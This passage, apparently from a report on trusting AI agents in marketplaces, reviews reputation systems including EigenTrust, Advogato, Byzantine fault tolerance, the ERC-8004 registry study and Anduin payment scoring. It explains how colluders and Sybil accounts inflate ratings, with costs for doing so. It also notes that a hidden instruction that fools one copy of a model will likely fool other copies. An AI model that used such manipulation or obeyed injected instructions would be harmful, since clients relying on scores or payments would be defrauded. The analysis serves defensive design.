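On a file-sharing network, users' computers, or peers, send files directly to one another. Some peers answered almost any request with a decoy, a file that was broken or not what the user had asked for. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring each peer by the ratings other peers give it, with more weight on ratings from peers that score well themselves.

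Each peer i counts its satisfactory and unsatisfactory downloads from every other peer j:

s_ij = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

If the algorithm used these counts directly, a peer could boost a friend by reporting a million good downloads. EigenTrust therefore sets negative counts to zero and turns the rest into shares that add up to 1 for each rater:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Peer i can then ask the peers it trusts for their opinions of peer k and weight each answer by its trust in the peer who gave it, which gives k a score of Σ_j c_ij c_jk. Repeating this step adds the opinions of the peers those peers trust, and so on. If C is the table of all the shares and t is the list of scores, each round replaces t with Cᵀt. Under the right conditions, the scores settle on the same values whichever peer starts the calculation. These values form the principal eigenvector of Cᵀ, which gives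 the algorithm its name.

This also describes a random walk, in which a walker moves from peer to peer, choosing the next one according to the current peer's shares. A peer's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there. Google's PageRank uses a similar walk to rank web pages. Peers that rate only each other are a danger, because a walker who enters their group never leaves.

Kamvar and colleagues' solution is to name a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. At each step, with probability a, the walker jumps to one of them:

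t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here p divides the jumps among the pre-trusted peers and is zero for everyone else. A peer that has rated no one positively uses p in place of its own shares. The jumps also ensure that the scores settle.

### Two colluders among five agents

Suppose five agents, A to E, hire one another. A, B and C do honest work, and each divides its trust equally between the other two. D and E do bad work and rate only each other. If no agents are pre-trusted and all five start with a score of 0.2, D and E stay level with the honest agents at 0.2, because they keep passing the same trust back and forth.

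Now suppose D does two good jobs for C. C's net counts are 4 for A, 4 for B, 2 for D and −3 for E, which has done three bad jobs. C now divides its trust among them in shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. In every round C passes a fifth of its score to D, and none of it comes back. D and E together hold 71% of all trust after 10 rounds, 98% after 50, and eventually all of it.

Making A pre-trusted, with a = 0.2, changes the result. The colluders' scores are now

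t_D = 0.8 × (0.2 t_C + t_E) and t_E = 0.8 t_D

so together they can get only 0.8 times C's score. Solving the equations for all five agents gives:

| Agent | No link to D: nobody pre-trusted | No link to D: A pre-trusted | C rates D: nobody pre-trusted | C rates D: A pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | about 0.5 | 0.10 |
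| E | 0.20 | 0 | about 0.5 | 0.08 |

The method depends heavily on choosing the right pre-trusted agents. If the designers had picked D by mistake, D would score 0.56, E would score 0.44 and the honest agents would score 0.

Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, proved a limit for PageRank that also applies to this kind of walk. If no walk starts at an attacker's accounts, the total score of those accounts is at most (1/a − 1) times the total pre-attack score of the users the attacker fooled, however many accounts the attacker creates. At a = 0.2 the multiplier is 4, which is a loose limit. A larger a tightens the limit but makes the scores depend less on users' reports and more on the designers' original choice.

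EigenTrust scores are also relative. A's 0.43 is its share of the total trust, not the fraction of its jobs that go well. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two peers with equal shares could both be excellent or both be mediocre. C rates E zero after three bad jobs, the same rating it would give an agent it had never worked with.

### From fake files to bad work

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network with 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted. When malicious peers made up 40% of the network and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fake if users chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Most of that 10% came from honest peers who shared bad files by mistake.

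Subtler attackers did better. When malicious peers supplied genuine files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. Other attackers divided the work, with "spies" supplying only genuine files and using the reputation they earned to recommend partners that supplied only fakes. These attackers needed about 400 genuine uploads to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker supplied both genuine and fake files. EigenTrust relies on the assumption that peers who supply genuine files also give honest ratings, which spies violate by giving false ratings.

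When users always picked the peer with the highest score, Kamvar and colleagues found that one peer ended up handling almost every request it could answer, and it was a different peer in each simulation run. They instead had users choose at random in proportion to the scores, with a 10% chance of trying a peer that scored zero. This lets newcomers receive requests, but an attacker can exploit it by repeatedly joining under new names.

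EigenTrust does not address the threat most relevant to the invoice company, which is a peer that sends a virus on every hundredth request and genuine files the rest of the time. Cutting fakes to 10% was an improvement for users, who could delete a fake song and try again. But a company could not accept 10% bad payments, or even one $50,000 payment to a fraudster.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) simulated EigenTrust in a market for agents. With a single type of work, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time when clients chose agents at random. EigenTrust lowered this rate to 3.9% when it had pre-trusted agents, but raised it to 23.0% when it had none.

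The researchers then added more types of work. Attackers built up a reputation by writing code well and praising one another, then moved into security reviews and did them badly. Attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time when agents were chosen at random, but 37.6% of the time with one EigenTrust score for all work, even with pre-trusted agents. Separate scores for each type of work, as in Chishti and colleagues' reputation cards, lowered this to 21.6%, about the same as random choice. *TrustFlow* (2026) also replaces the single number with a list of scores for different fields.

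Zhang, Ma and colleagues' own version cut the attack success rate to 2.9%. It lets reputation carry over between related types of work and takes an agent's deposit when there is proof of fraud. The penalty accounted for most of the reduction, since attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time without it. The false-positive rate was 55%, which the researchers accept is far too high for real use.

### Vouching for a key

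A certificate authority is an organisation that confirms which cryptographic key belongs to which name. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which an authority has signed the bank's domain name and key. The browser accepts the certificate if it can trace the signature back to a root authority on its built-in list.

In this system, any root authority can vouch for any name. Levien noted in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004) that browsers came with dozens of root keys and that an attacker who obtained one could reassign names at will. If 50 authorities each had an independent 1% chance of a break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year would be 39%.

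A web of trust works without central authorities. Users sign the keys of people whose identity they have checked, and someone who wants to verify an unfamiliar key looks for a chain of signatures leading to it from a person they know. *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models* describes such a network as a way to determine whether a key belongs to a particular name. If one chain is enough, a single careless signature can let in any number of false keys. Levien describes a stricter rule, from Reiter and Stubblebine, that requires several chains with no person in common.

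In both systems, as with a signed agent card, a signature shows only who holds the key, not how the holder behaves. A chain of signatures doesn't establish good behavior either, because someone can check passports carefully and know nothing about how their holders run their businesses. Some systems account for this by marking a person as trustworthy but not trusted to vouch for others.

People can also make the opposite mistake and vouch for conduct without checking the key. On Advogato, a website for free-software developers, someone opened a fake account under the name "rms", the initials of the well-known programmer Richard Stallman. By December 2004, 288 users had certified it at the highest level, Master. One of them suspected that it was fake but certified it anyway, reasoning that Stallman deserved the honour.

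### Advogato's limit on bad accounts

*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) first proposed a way to limit such mistakes when checking keys, and Levien launched Advogato in 1999 to test it. Developers on the site certified each other, and the site treated trust as a flow through these certifications from a few chosen accounts, called the seed.

Each account has a capacity that depends on its distance from the seed. On Advogato this was 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away and 50 for those three steps away. Each accepted account uses one unit of flow and can pass on the rest. The software accepts as many accounts as the flow can reach. If an attacker fools one user three steps from the seed, at most 49 of the attacker's accounts can be accepted through that user, even if the attacker creates a million.

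More generally, the number of bad accounts accepted is at most the sum of (capacity − 1) over all the users who were fooled. This limit does not guarantee that any particular impostor is kept out, and an attacker can raise it by raising some of the capacities. In Ruderman's example, the attacker fools 400 distant users with a capacity of 1 each and one central user with a capacity of 400, so the limit appears to be 399 bad accounts. If an attacker's account near the centre then certifies the 400 distant users, they move closer to the seed and their capacities rise to 25 each, which raises the limit to 9,999.

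Levien reported very little spam or abuse on Advogato but called the evidence anecdotal. Attackers also had little to gain there beyond the right to post, whereas an invoice agent with a good reputation could be worth a lot of money to a thief.

### Agreement without a score

The company could avoid scores by giving each invoice to several agents and comparing their answers. Engineers use this approach to protect important services, running copies of a program, called replicas, on separate machines. They want the service to survive even Byzantine faults, in which a machine may do anything, including sending false information and coordinating with other faulty machines. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which compares the machines to generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors.

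Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a protocol that works over the internet. To tolerate f faulty replicas, it needs at least 3f + 1 in total. The reason is that f faulty replicas may never reply, so with n replicas the service has to be able to proceed after n − f replies. But the silent replicas may just be slow, and f of the replies may come from faulty ones. The honest replies must still outnumber the faulty ones:

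n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

Four replicas can tolerate one fault, and seven can tolerate two. If at most f replicas are faulty, the client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them must be honest. The client doesn't need to know which replicas are faulty or how any of them behaved in the past.

The guarantee covers how the replicas process a request, but not whether the request is sound. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that a faulty sensor can supply a meaningless value, and that the best the machines can do is ensure they all use the same value. If a fraudster has changed the bank details on an invoice, seven honest replicas could agree to pay the fraudster.

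### Seven agents and one model

The 3f + 1 rule holds whatever the cause of the faults, but it is useful only if more than f faults are unlikely. Castro and Liskov therefore assume that replicas fail independently. They recommend giving each one different code, a different operating system and a different administrator.

Suppose the company uses seven agents, each of which fails on 1.5% of invoices. If their failures are independent, three or more agents will fail on the same invoice about once in 8,900 invoices. If all seven run on one model and always fail together, this happens once in 67 invoices. Even if a shared weakness causes only a tenth of each agent's failures, all seven fail together on 0.15% of invoices, about 13 times the rate at which three or more would fail together if their failures were independent. A fraudster makes this worse, because a hidden instruction that fools one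 copy of a model will probably fool the others.

Using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate. A company that chose the seven highest-scoring agents might therefore get seven that make the same mistakes.

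*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because when something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a voting system that accounts for shared errors. The system assumes that errors may be highly correlated among agents that share a model family, prompt or document collection, unless test data justify a lower estimate. It also selects voters with different models and roles. The company would need to know which model each agent uses, but an operator may not disclose this.

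### Tasks without a single answer

Castro and Liskov also require replicas to be deterministic, so that honest ones always return the same result, but honest agents often return different results. Seven agents asked to reply to a supplier about a disputed invoice could write seven different letters, all acceptable. Someone would have to judge which letters amounted to the same answer, and if the judge were another language model, it could make mistakes too.

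Researchers therefore tend to use tasks whose answers are easy to compare. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) gives numbers and yes-or-no safety labels as examples. Paying an invoice is partly this kind of task, because software can check whether the agents chose the same payee, account and amount. The company could also have one agent propose a payment and the others vote on it.

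Language models can struggle to agree even on a number. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, ran hundreds of simulations in which agents had no preference about which number they chose. Groups did not reliably agree even when every agent was honest, and larger groups did worse. The groups that failed mostly ran out of time or stalled. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), groups with 15 honest agents sometimes failed to agree even when there were fewer hostile agents than the theoretical limit. Those agents used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so stronger models might do better. The company could avoid the problem by having ordinary software collect and count the agents' answers.

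*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found the opposite on school mathematics problems, where groups of agents still reached agreement with up to six malicious members, or 86% of the group. This is consistent with the theory, because the theory's guarantee must hold against every possible attack and an experiment tests only some. The agents could also work out the answer themselves instead of relying on the majority, whereas an agent with only an invoice cannot verify a supplier's new bank details on its own.

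### What agent scoring inherits

The older models deal with narrower questions than whether an agent will do a job well:

| Model | What it assesses | Who can check | How stable the subject is | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | Whether a peer supplies genuine files | Anyone who opens the file | A peer can change, but a file stays the same | Scores that settle, but nothing about the next file |
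| Certificate authority | Whether a key belongs to a name | The authority | Stable until the key changes hands | The right key, if every root authority is sound |
| Web of trust | Whether a key belongs to a name | People who know the owner | Stable until the key changes hands | The right key, if the signers were careful |
| Advogato | Whether someone belongs to a community | Other members | People's skills change slowly | A limit on bad accounts, given who was fooled |
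| Byzantine fault tolerance | Whether replicas return the same result | The client's software | Every replica runs a fixed, deterministic program | Correct processing with up to f faults among 3f + 1 replicas |
| Agent trust score | How well an agent does open-ended work | Often only an expert, sometimes nobody | The operator can change the model overnight | At most a statistical bound |

Each older model also starts with something users already accept, such as the founders of a network, a browser's list of certificate authorities or a fixed group of replicas. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, point out that participants in open agent networks may share no identity provider or reputation system. A rating service can choose the pre-trusted raters itself, but its clients then depend on that choice.

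The company could instead choose its own trusted parties, such as its auditor and a few long-standing business partners, and calculate scores by starting from their ratings and working outwards. Kamvar and colleagues propose something similar, blending the network's scores with a user's own experience. If none of the company's contacts, or their contacts, has ever hired the invoice agent, it will score zero, the same as an agent they have all found to be bad.

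## Fake identities and false ratings

Suppose forty clients rated the invoice agent's 200 jobs, and the company has never heard of any of them. The agent's score would be the same whether these clients were forty separate businesses or forty accounts that the agent's operator opened in an afternoon.

In a Sybil attack, one person creates many fake identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. An agent's operator can use these fake accounts to praise its own agent or give a competitor's agent bad ratings.

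### Why fake accounts are hard to rule out

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers were different parties. He assumed that the computer knew the strangers only through their messages and that no central authority vouched for anyone. He also assumed, in the defence's favour, that messages always arrived and that attackers could not break encryption.

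Without an authority to verify identities, a computer can give each stranger a test that uses up some resource. For example, it can send each one a different puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but only one to check. A fraudster posing as forty clients then has to solve forty puzzles in the time allowed for one.

This defence has two weaknesses. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times as much computing power can pass as 50 participants. The computer also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve puzzles for one identity after another, without limit.

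Fake identities can also get in when accepted participants vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for it, ten colluding participants can admit as many fake accounts as they like. Even a lone attacker with modest resources can gain multiple identities if the honest participants run their tests at different times. Among 1,000 honest participants, it can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

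Douceur concluded that strangers can prove they are distinct only under three conditions. All participants must have nearly equal resources, they must all test one another at the same time, and the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network, and they are no more realistic for a rating service, whose clients may range from one-person firms to cloud providers and may join on any day.

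A trusted authority can help by checking who the clients are. For example, a rating service could accept ratings only from companies whose registration documents it had checked, which would make each fake client much more expensive. But a fraudster could still register several companies, and real clients can sell or trade good ratings, as the men who tried to sell the fake painting on eBay did.

### Copying the whole network

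Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a large class of rating formulas cannot stop people from gaining an advantage with fake accounts.

A symmetric reputation function uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores account names. A reputation function is Sybil-proof if no agent can use fake accounts to catch up with an agent ranked above it. According to a known theorem, no symmetric function is Sybil-proof except in trivial cases, such as giving every agent the same score, which would make the scores useless.

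The proof describes an attack. Suppose agent A has the highest score on a marketplace and agent D has a lower one. D's operator opens a new account as a copy of each existing one, including A′, the copy of A. The operator then makes the copies give each other the same ratings that the originals gave each other.

The marketplace now has two identical halves with no ratings between them. Swapping the halves would change only the names, so a symmetric function must give A′ the same score as A. D's operator owns A′ and can now offer work under that name without having deceived any honest clients.

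### Scores from one company's viewpoint

The proof does not apply if the calculation starts from a particular account. The copied half of the marketplace contains a fake version of the invoice company, but the real company knows which account is its own. If it scores agents by following chains of ratings that start with its own ratings, every copy scores zero, because no chain leads from the real half to the copied half.

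EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers break the symmetry in a similar way. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores built from paths or flows through the network are Sybil-proof. The drawback is that these scores depend on the starting point, so two companies can get different scores for the same agent. A rating service that publishes one number for everyone has to choose a starting point for its clients.

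A maximum-flow score limits what an attacker can gain from fake accounts. It treats each past dealing as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of work or money involved. An agent's score is the greatest amount that could flow through all the pipes together from the company evaluating the agent to the agent itself. An attacker can add pipes of any size between its own accounts, but flow can reach those accounts only through the attacker's dealings with honest parties, so no fake account can score higher than those dealings allow.

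Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can still profit from many accounts with modest scores. Suppose an attacker earns a score of 50 by doing one honest $50 job for a business the company trusts. It then opens 100 accounts and records a fake $50 job with each. Each new account now also has a score (maximum flow) of 50.

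None of these accounts outranks the attacker, so the score still counts as Sybil-proof in Cheng and Friedman's sense. But if the company trusts any agent with a score of 50 to handle a $50 bill, it could lose $5,000 to the 100 accounts. To prevent this, the company would need to limit its total exposure to all the agents it reaches through that one business.

### A public registry of agents and ratings

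ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, lets almost anyone rate an agent. It has three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a token that points to a registration file, where the operator can list the agent's services.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients.
- The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study from June 2026, examined all registrations and feedback on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains. The data run from the launch of the registries, in late January on Ethereum and early February on the other two, to 13 May. The researchers found no working Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains.

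| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
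| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the registrations belong to agents that a client could hire. The 3%, 4% and 15% figures are based on the service addresses that operators declared, so they may include agents whose listed service does not work. On Ethereum, 53% of the tokens did not point to any file.

Some of these empty registrations have an innocent explanation, since a platform may reserve identities in bulk and hand them out to users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens. Other registrations look mass-produced. For example, 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share the same description of an AI-driven trading agent.

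### Four conditions for a usable score

The study lists four conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on an average of the feedback. The registry met none of them.

**The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** The registry accepts almost any number, along with free-text tags describing what it measures. Clients have recorded ratings out of 5 and out of 100, yes-or-no answers, and revenue in dollars. If one client gives an agent 90 out of 100 and another records that it earned $1,600, the average is 845, which is meaningless. Averaging only records with the same tag doesn't solve this, because some clients use the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100.

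**A few hostile raters must not be able to move the score at will.** The registry's summary function returns a mean, and if rating values have no practical limit, a single rating can move that mean to any value.

A trustworthy rating must come from a real interaction. Clients can attach proof of payment or a link to the task, but almost none do, and the registry does not check what they attach. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the records with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as among those without any evidence. They also found that only 6.2% of reviewers had sent at least one payment of the kind that agents on Base typically accept, and even those reviewers may have paid a different agent from the one they rated.

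**Manipulating the score must cost more than it can earn.** On Base, the median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 was about a quarter of a cent. The median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70, 259 times as much. These sums are tiny, so attackers had little to gain from most agents at the time. But a fake rating would cost the same if the agent started handling $50,000 invoices.

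At these prices, even Cheng and Friedman's attack is affordable. Copying all 122,798 feedback records on Base would cost roughly $330, plus the fees for registering the copied agents.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five honest clients rate an agent 60, 62, 65, 66 and 67. The mean is 64. To move the mean of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker needs to add one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

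If an agent has five ratings with a mean of 64, a sixth rating of 6 × 90 − 5 × 64 = 220 raises the mean to 90. The same method can ruin a good agent's score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that mean down to zero.

The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, or the average of the middle two. Before the attack it is 65. The fake 220 goes to the end of the list and shifts the middle by half a place, raising the median to 65.5. A fake rating of a million would have the same effect, because only its position in the list matters.

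The registry could also limit ratings to between 0 and 100. An attacker would then need 13 ratings of 100 to raise the mean to 90:

(5 × 64 + 13 × 100) / 18 = 90

But six fake ratings of 100 would be enough to raise the median to 100, because they would outnumber the five honest ones. A median protects against a dishonest minority, but someone who can open accounts for a fraction of a cent each can easily open enough to outnumber the honest raters.

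Most agents in the study had few ratings, so it would take few fake ones to outnumber them. Rated agents averaged two ratings on Ethereum and about four on Base. Even with each rating capped at 100, the median agent on each chain needed only one more top rating to reach a mean of 90.

The study recommends combining ratings with a median or a trimmed mean (which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings) and limiting how much any one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The study also recommends applying the limit to groups of accounts that appear to share an owner, because a per-account limit alone would encourage an attacker to open more accounts.

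### How shared funding reveals suspected Sybils

The registry's only rule against fake ratings bars an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it. An owner can get around this by rating the agent from another wallet (a blockchain account).

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and someone has to send it. The researchers identified the first account to fund each reviewer, then the first account to fund that one, and so on back to the original source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, even if they worked on different blockchains.

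Shared funding suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it. Two strangers might have the same first funder because they bought currency from the same exchange, or two employees because their company set up their wallets. The study excludes smart contracts as funders but doesn't describe a similar rule for exchanges, and it gives no false-positive rate. The method can also miss fake accounts, because a careful attacker could fund each wallet from a different source.

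The reviewers' behaviour makes some cases of suspected false ratings much more convincing. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

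Removing the flagged feedback left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum with no ratings, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base. Among agents that still had some ratings, the flagged feedback had raised the median affected agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings appeared most often on agents with working registrations.

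Much of the suspicious feedback on Base seems to come from software that rated every agent it could find, including thousands with no registration file, rather than from attackers praising their own agents. The study did not examine whether any of the suspicious feedback caused clients to lose money.

### Who should filter the ratings

Ethereum's specification acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and the raw average is not intended as a trust score. The standard's role is to publish feedback in a common format, and other organisations are expected to build scoring services and decide which reviewers to believe. Accordingly, anyone who calls the registry's summary function must supply a list of reviewers to include.

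Leaving the filtering to others is reasonable, because different clients need different filters and complex calculations are expensive on a blockchain. But the registry is not much use until someone builds a good filter. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that the expected systems for rating reviewers had not yet appeared. On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged reviewers wrote 96% of the feedback, so a scoring service that discarded their ratings would have very little left.

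Ethereum's August 2025 draft of the standard let clients rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted their task. This would have kept out strangers who had never hired the agent, but an operator could still have authorised its own fake clients or refused to authorise a client it expected to complain. The contract now in use drops this requirement, so strangers can attack an agent's reputation as well as inflate it.

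Requiring proof of payment for every rating gives limited protection against false ratings, because an operator can pay its own agent from another wallet, get the money back and lose only the transaction fees. A payment is stronger evidence that a rating is genuine if the payer cannot recover the money.

### Scoring agents by who pays them

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose ignoring ratings and using only payments. Their system scores service providers separately for each buyer, starting from those the buyer already pays. They did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied.

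Anduin represents past payments as a graph in which a line joins each buyer to each provider it has paid. It looks for three-step routes through the graph: from the buyer to a provider it has paid, then to another of that provider's customers, and then to a provider that is new to the buyer. It measures how much trust can flow through the payments along these routes.

Suppose the invoice company has paid $4 to a scanning service. Two other customers of that service, X and Y, have also paid the invoice agent:

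| Payer | Paid to the scanning service | Paid to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $4 | – |
| Customer X | $8 | $8 |
| Customer Y | $1 | $1 |

The strictest version of Anduin uses the maximum flow as an agent's score. Customers X and Y could carry $9 between them, but only $4 leaves the company, so the invoice agent scores 4.

This version produces many ties, because every well-connected provider reaches the same ceiling. Ramji and colleagues therefore offer two looser versions. The summation version considers each shared customer separately and lets each use the company's full $4. Customer X contributes 4, Y contributes 1, and the agent scores 5. The amplified version multiplies the company's $4 by the number of shared customers, which gives $8, and divides the total among them to produce the largest flow. Customer X can carry all $8, so the agent scores 8.

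### What a fake customer has to pay

Suppose a fraudster wants its agent to outrank the invoice agent. It creates a fake customer that pays the fraudster's agent $1,000. The money goes back to the fraudster, so this costs only a transaction fee. But the fake customer also has to pay the scanning service, which is honest and keeps the money. If the fake customer pays the service $3, the fraudster's agent scores 3 in all three versions.

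In general, if the fraudster's fake customers pay a total of m to the buyer's known providers, then

score of the fraudster's agent ≤ m

All trust that reaches the fraudster's agent has to pass from a known provider to a fake customer, and the links between them have a total capacity of m. Splitting the same payments among a thousand fake customers doesn't increase that total.

The strict version also caps each provider's score at the total the buyer has paid to all the providers it knows, which is $4 in this example. The fraudster could spend $4 to tie with the invoice agent, but spending more would not put it ahead. In the amplified version, it could get ahead by paying the scanning service just over $8 through three fake customers.

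Both limits assume that the buyer's known providers are honest. If the fraudster owns the scanning service, they also get back what the fake customers pay there. In the two looser versions, each extra fake customer could then add up to $4 to the score for a few cents in fees. The strict version would still limit the score to $4. A patient fraudster could become a known provider by running a cheap, useful service until enough buyers had paid for it.

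The first limit also holds only if no honest customer has paid the fraudster's agent. An agent that earns honest customers through good work and then turns to fraud keeps the score those customers gave it.

### How well Anduin predicts purchases

Ramji and colleagues collected data on 66 million payments totalling $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026 over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests. The median payment was one cent. They calculated scores from the 90 days up to 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days.

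Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 813 could serve as test cases. The rest either made no more payments in those 30 days or did not try a new provider that at least two buyers had already paid. The results therefore describe an unusually active group, less than 1% of all buyers.

For each test buyer, Anduin ranked an average of 381 possible providers. The researchers then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first for all 813 buyers, or among the top five. They compared Anduin with three simpler rankings:

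| Ranking method | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-five place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Amount that shared customers paid | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Anduin, summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

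A standard way to recommend products is to count the customers they share with products the buyer has already bought. This method predicts purchases about as well as amplified Anduin, but it is 23 times cheaper to manipulate, because a fake customer needs to make only one tiny payment to a known provider. Calculating a score from the buyer's viewpoint is therefore not enough to stop a Sybil attack, and the score also has to depend on something that costs the attacker money.

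The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. Ramji and colleagues also report a slightly higher accuracy of 23.6% for a version that uses the logarithm of the amount paid, but they did not calculate the cost of attacking that version.

Other attacks are cheaper. Reaching the top five costs 4% of the buyers' spending, and a top-five place may be enough if a buyer's software tries several providers from the list. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone costs $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer spent. An attacker can also reuse fake customers, much as in Stannat and colleagues' example. Once the fake customers have paid the honest providers, they can pay five of the attacker's agents instead of one, filling the top five places for little more than the extra fees.

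The strength of Anduin's economic guarantee depends on how much buyers have spent in the past, not on how much they are about to risk. A few thousand dollars is a serious obstacle for someone selling one-cent web requests, but it would hardly discourage a fraudster who hopes to receive a single $50,000 payment.

### Payment is not proof of quality

The tests measure whether Anduin can predict a buyer's next purchase, not whether the purchase turned out well. A buyer usually pays for a request before seeing the result, and the payment stays in the graph even if the result is useless. The first buyers to use a bad invoice agent would therefore raise its score by paying it.

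Repeat business is better evidence, because a dissatisfied client is less likely to come back. But 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in the 90-day data had only one payment between them. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the separate days on which a buyer had paid a provider, which raised the amplified version's accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5%. This would also slow an attacker, who would have to keep the fake customers active for weeks, but the researchers could not put a price on the delay, so they left this version out of their attack tests.

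Even repeated payments can't reveal a mistake that the client hasn't noticed. If the invoice agent overpays a supplier by 1% every month, its clients may keep paying the agent for years, and every payment will count in its favour. Anduin also has no scores to show a company that has never bought from any provider, and no score for an agent that none of the company's fellow customers has paid. The invoice company could still ask the agent's operator for the names of a few clients, confirm independently that they exist, and ask them how they checked the agent's work.

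## When the fear of losing a reputation keeps an operator honest

Even if the invoice agent's record is genuine, long and up to date, its operator could still decide to steal the next payment. But the operator may hold back if the theft would cost it more in lost business than it could steal.

### What the operator stands to lose

Suppose the agent earns its operator a profit of $500 a month, and every client would leave for good after a theft. The operator values each month's income at a fraction β of the month before, because later money is worth less and the business might not last. Its future income is then worth

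500β + 500β² + 500β³ + … = 500β / (1 − β)

Honesty is more profitable if the operator's future business is worth more than the amount it could steal. At β = 0.99, that business is worth $49,500, which is enough to deter the theft of a $5,000 payment but not a $50,000 one. At β = 0.95, it is worth only $9,500. An operator that plans to close next month has almost no future business to lose.

The calculation also assumes that clients notice the theft. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, drops that assumption. He studies networks that pay outsiders to supply services such as data storage, and that punish a failed check by taking part of the supplier's deposit and putting the supplier on probation at lower pay. Honesty pays only if

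deposit lost + discounted future income lost ≥ gain from cheating / added chance of failing a check

For example, if a check fails 2% of honest jobs and 12% of dishonest ones, cheating raises the chance of failing by 10 percentage points, so deterring a $500 gain takes a penalty of at least $5,000. The penalty has to be large enough to deter the most tempting form of cheating at the most tempting moment, not just cheating on average. If some form of cheating passes the check as often as honest work does, such as skimming 1% from bills nobody audits, no penalty based on that check can deter it.

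### Starting again under a new name

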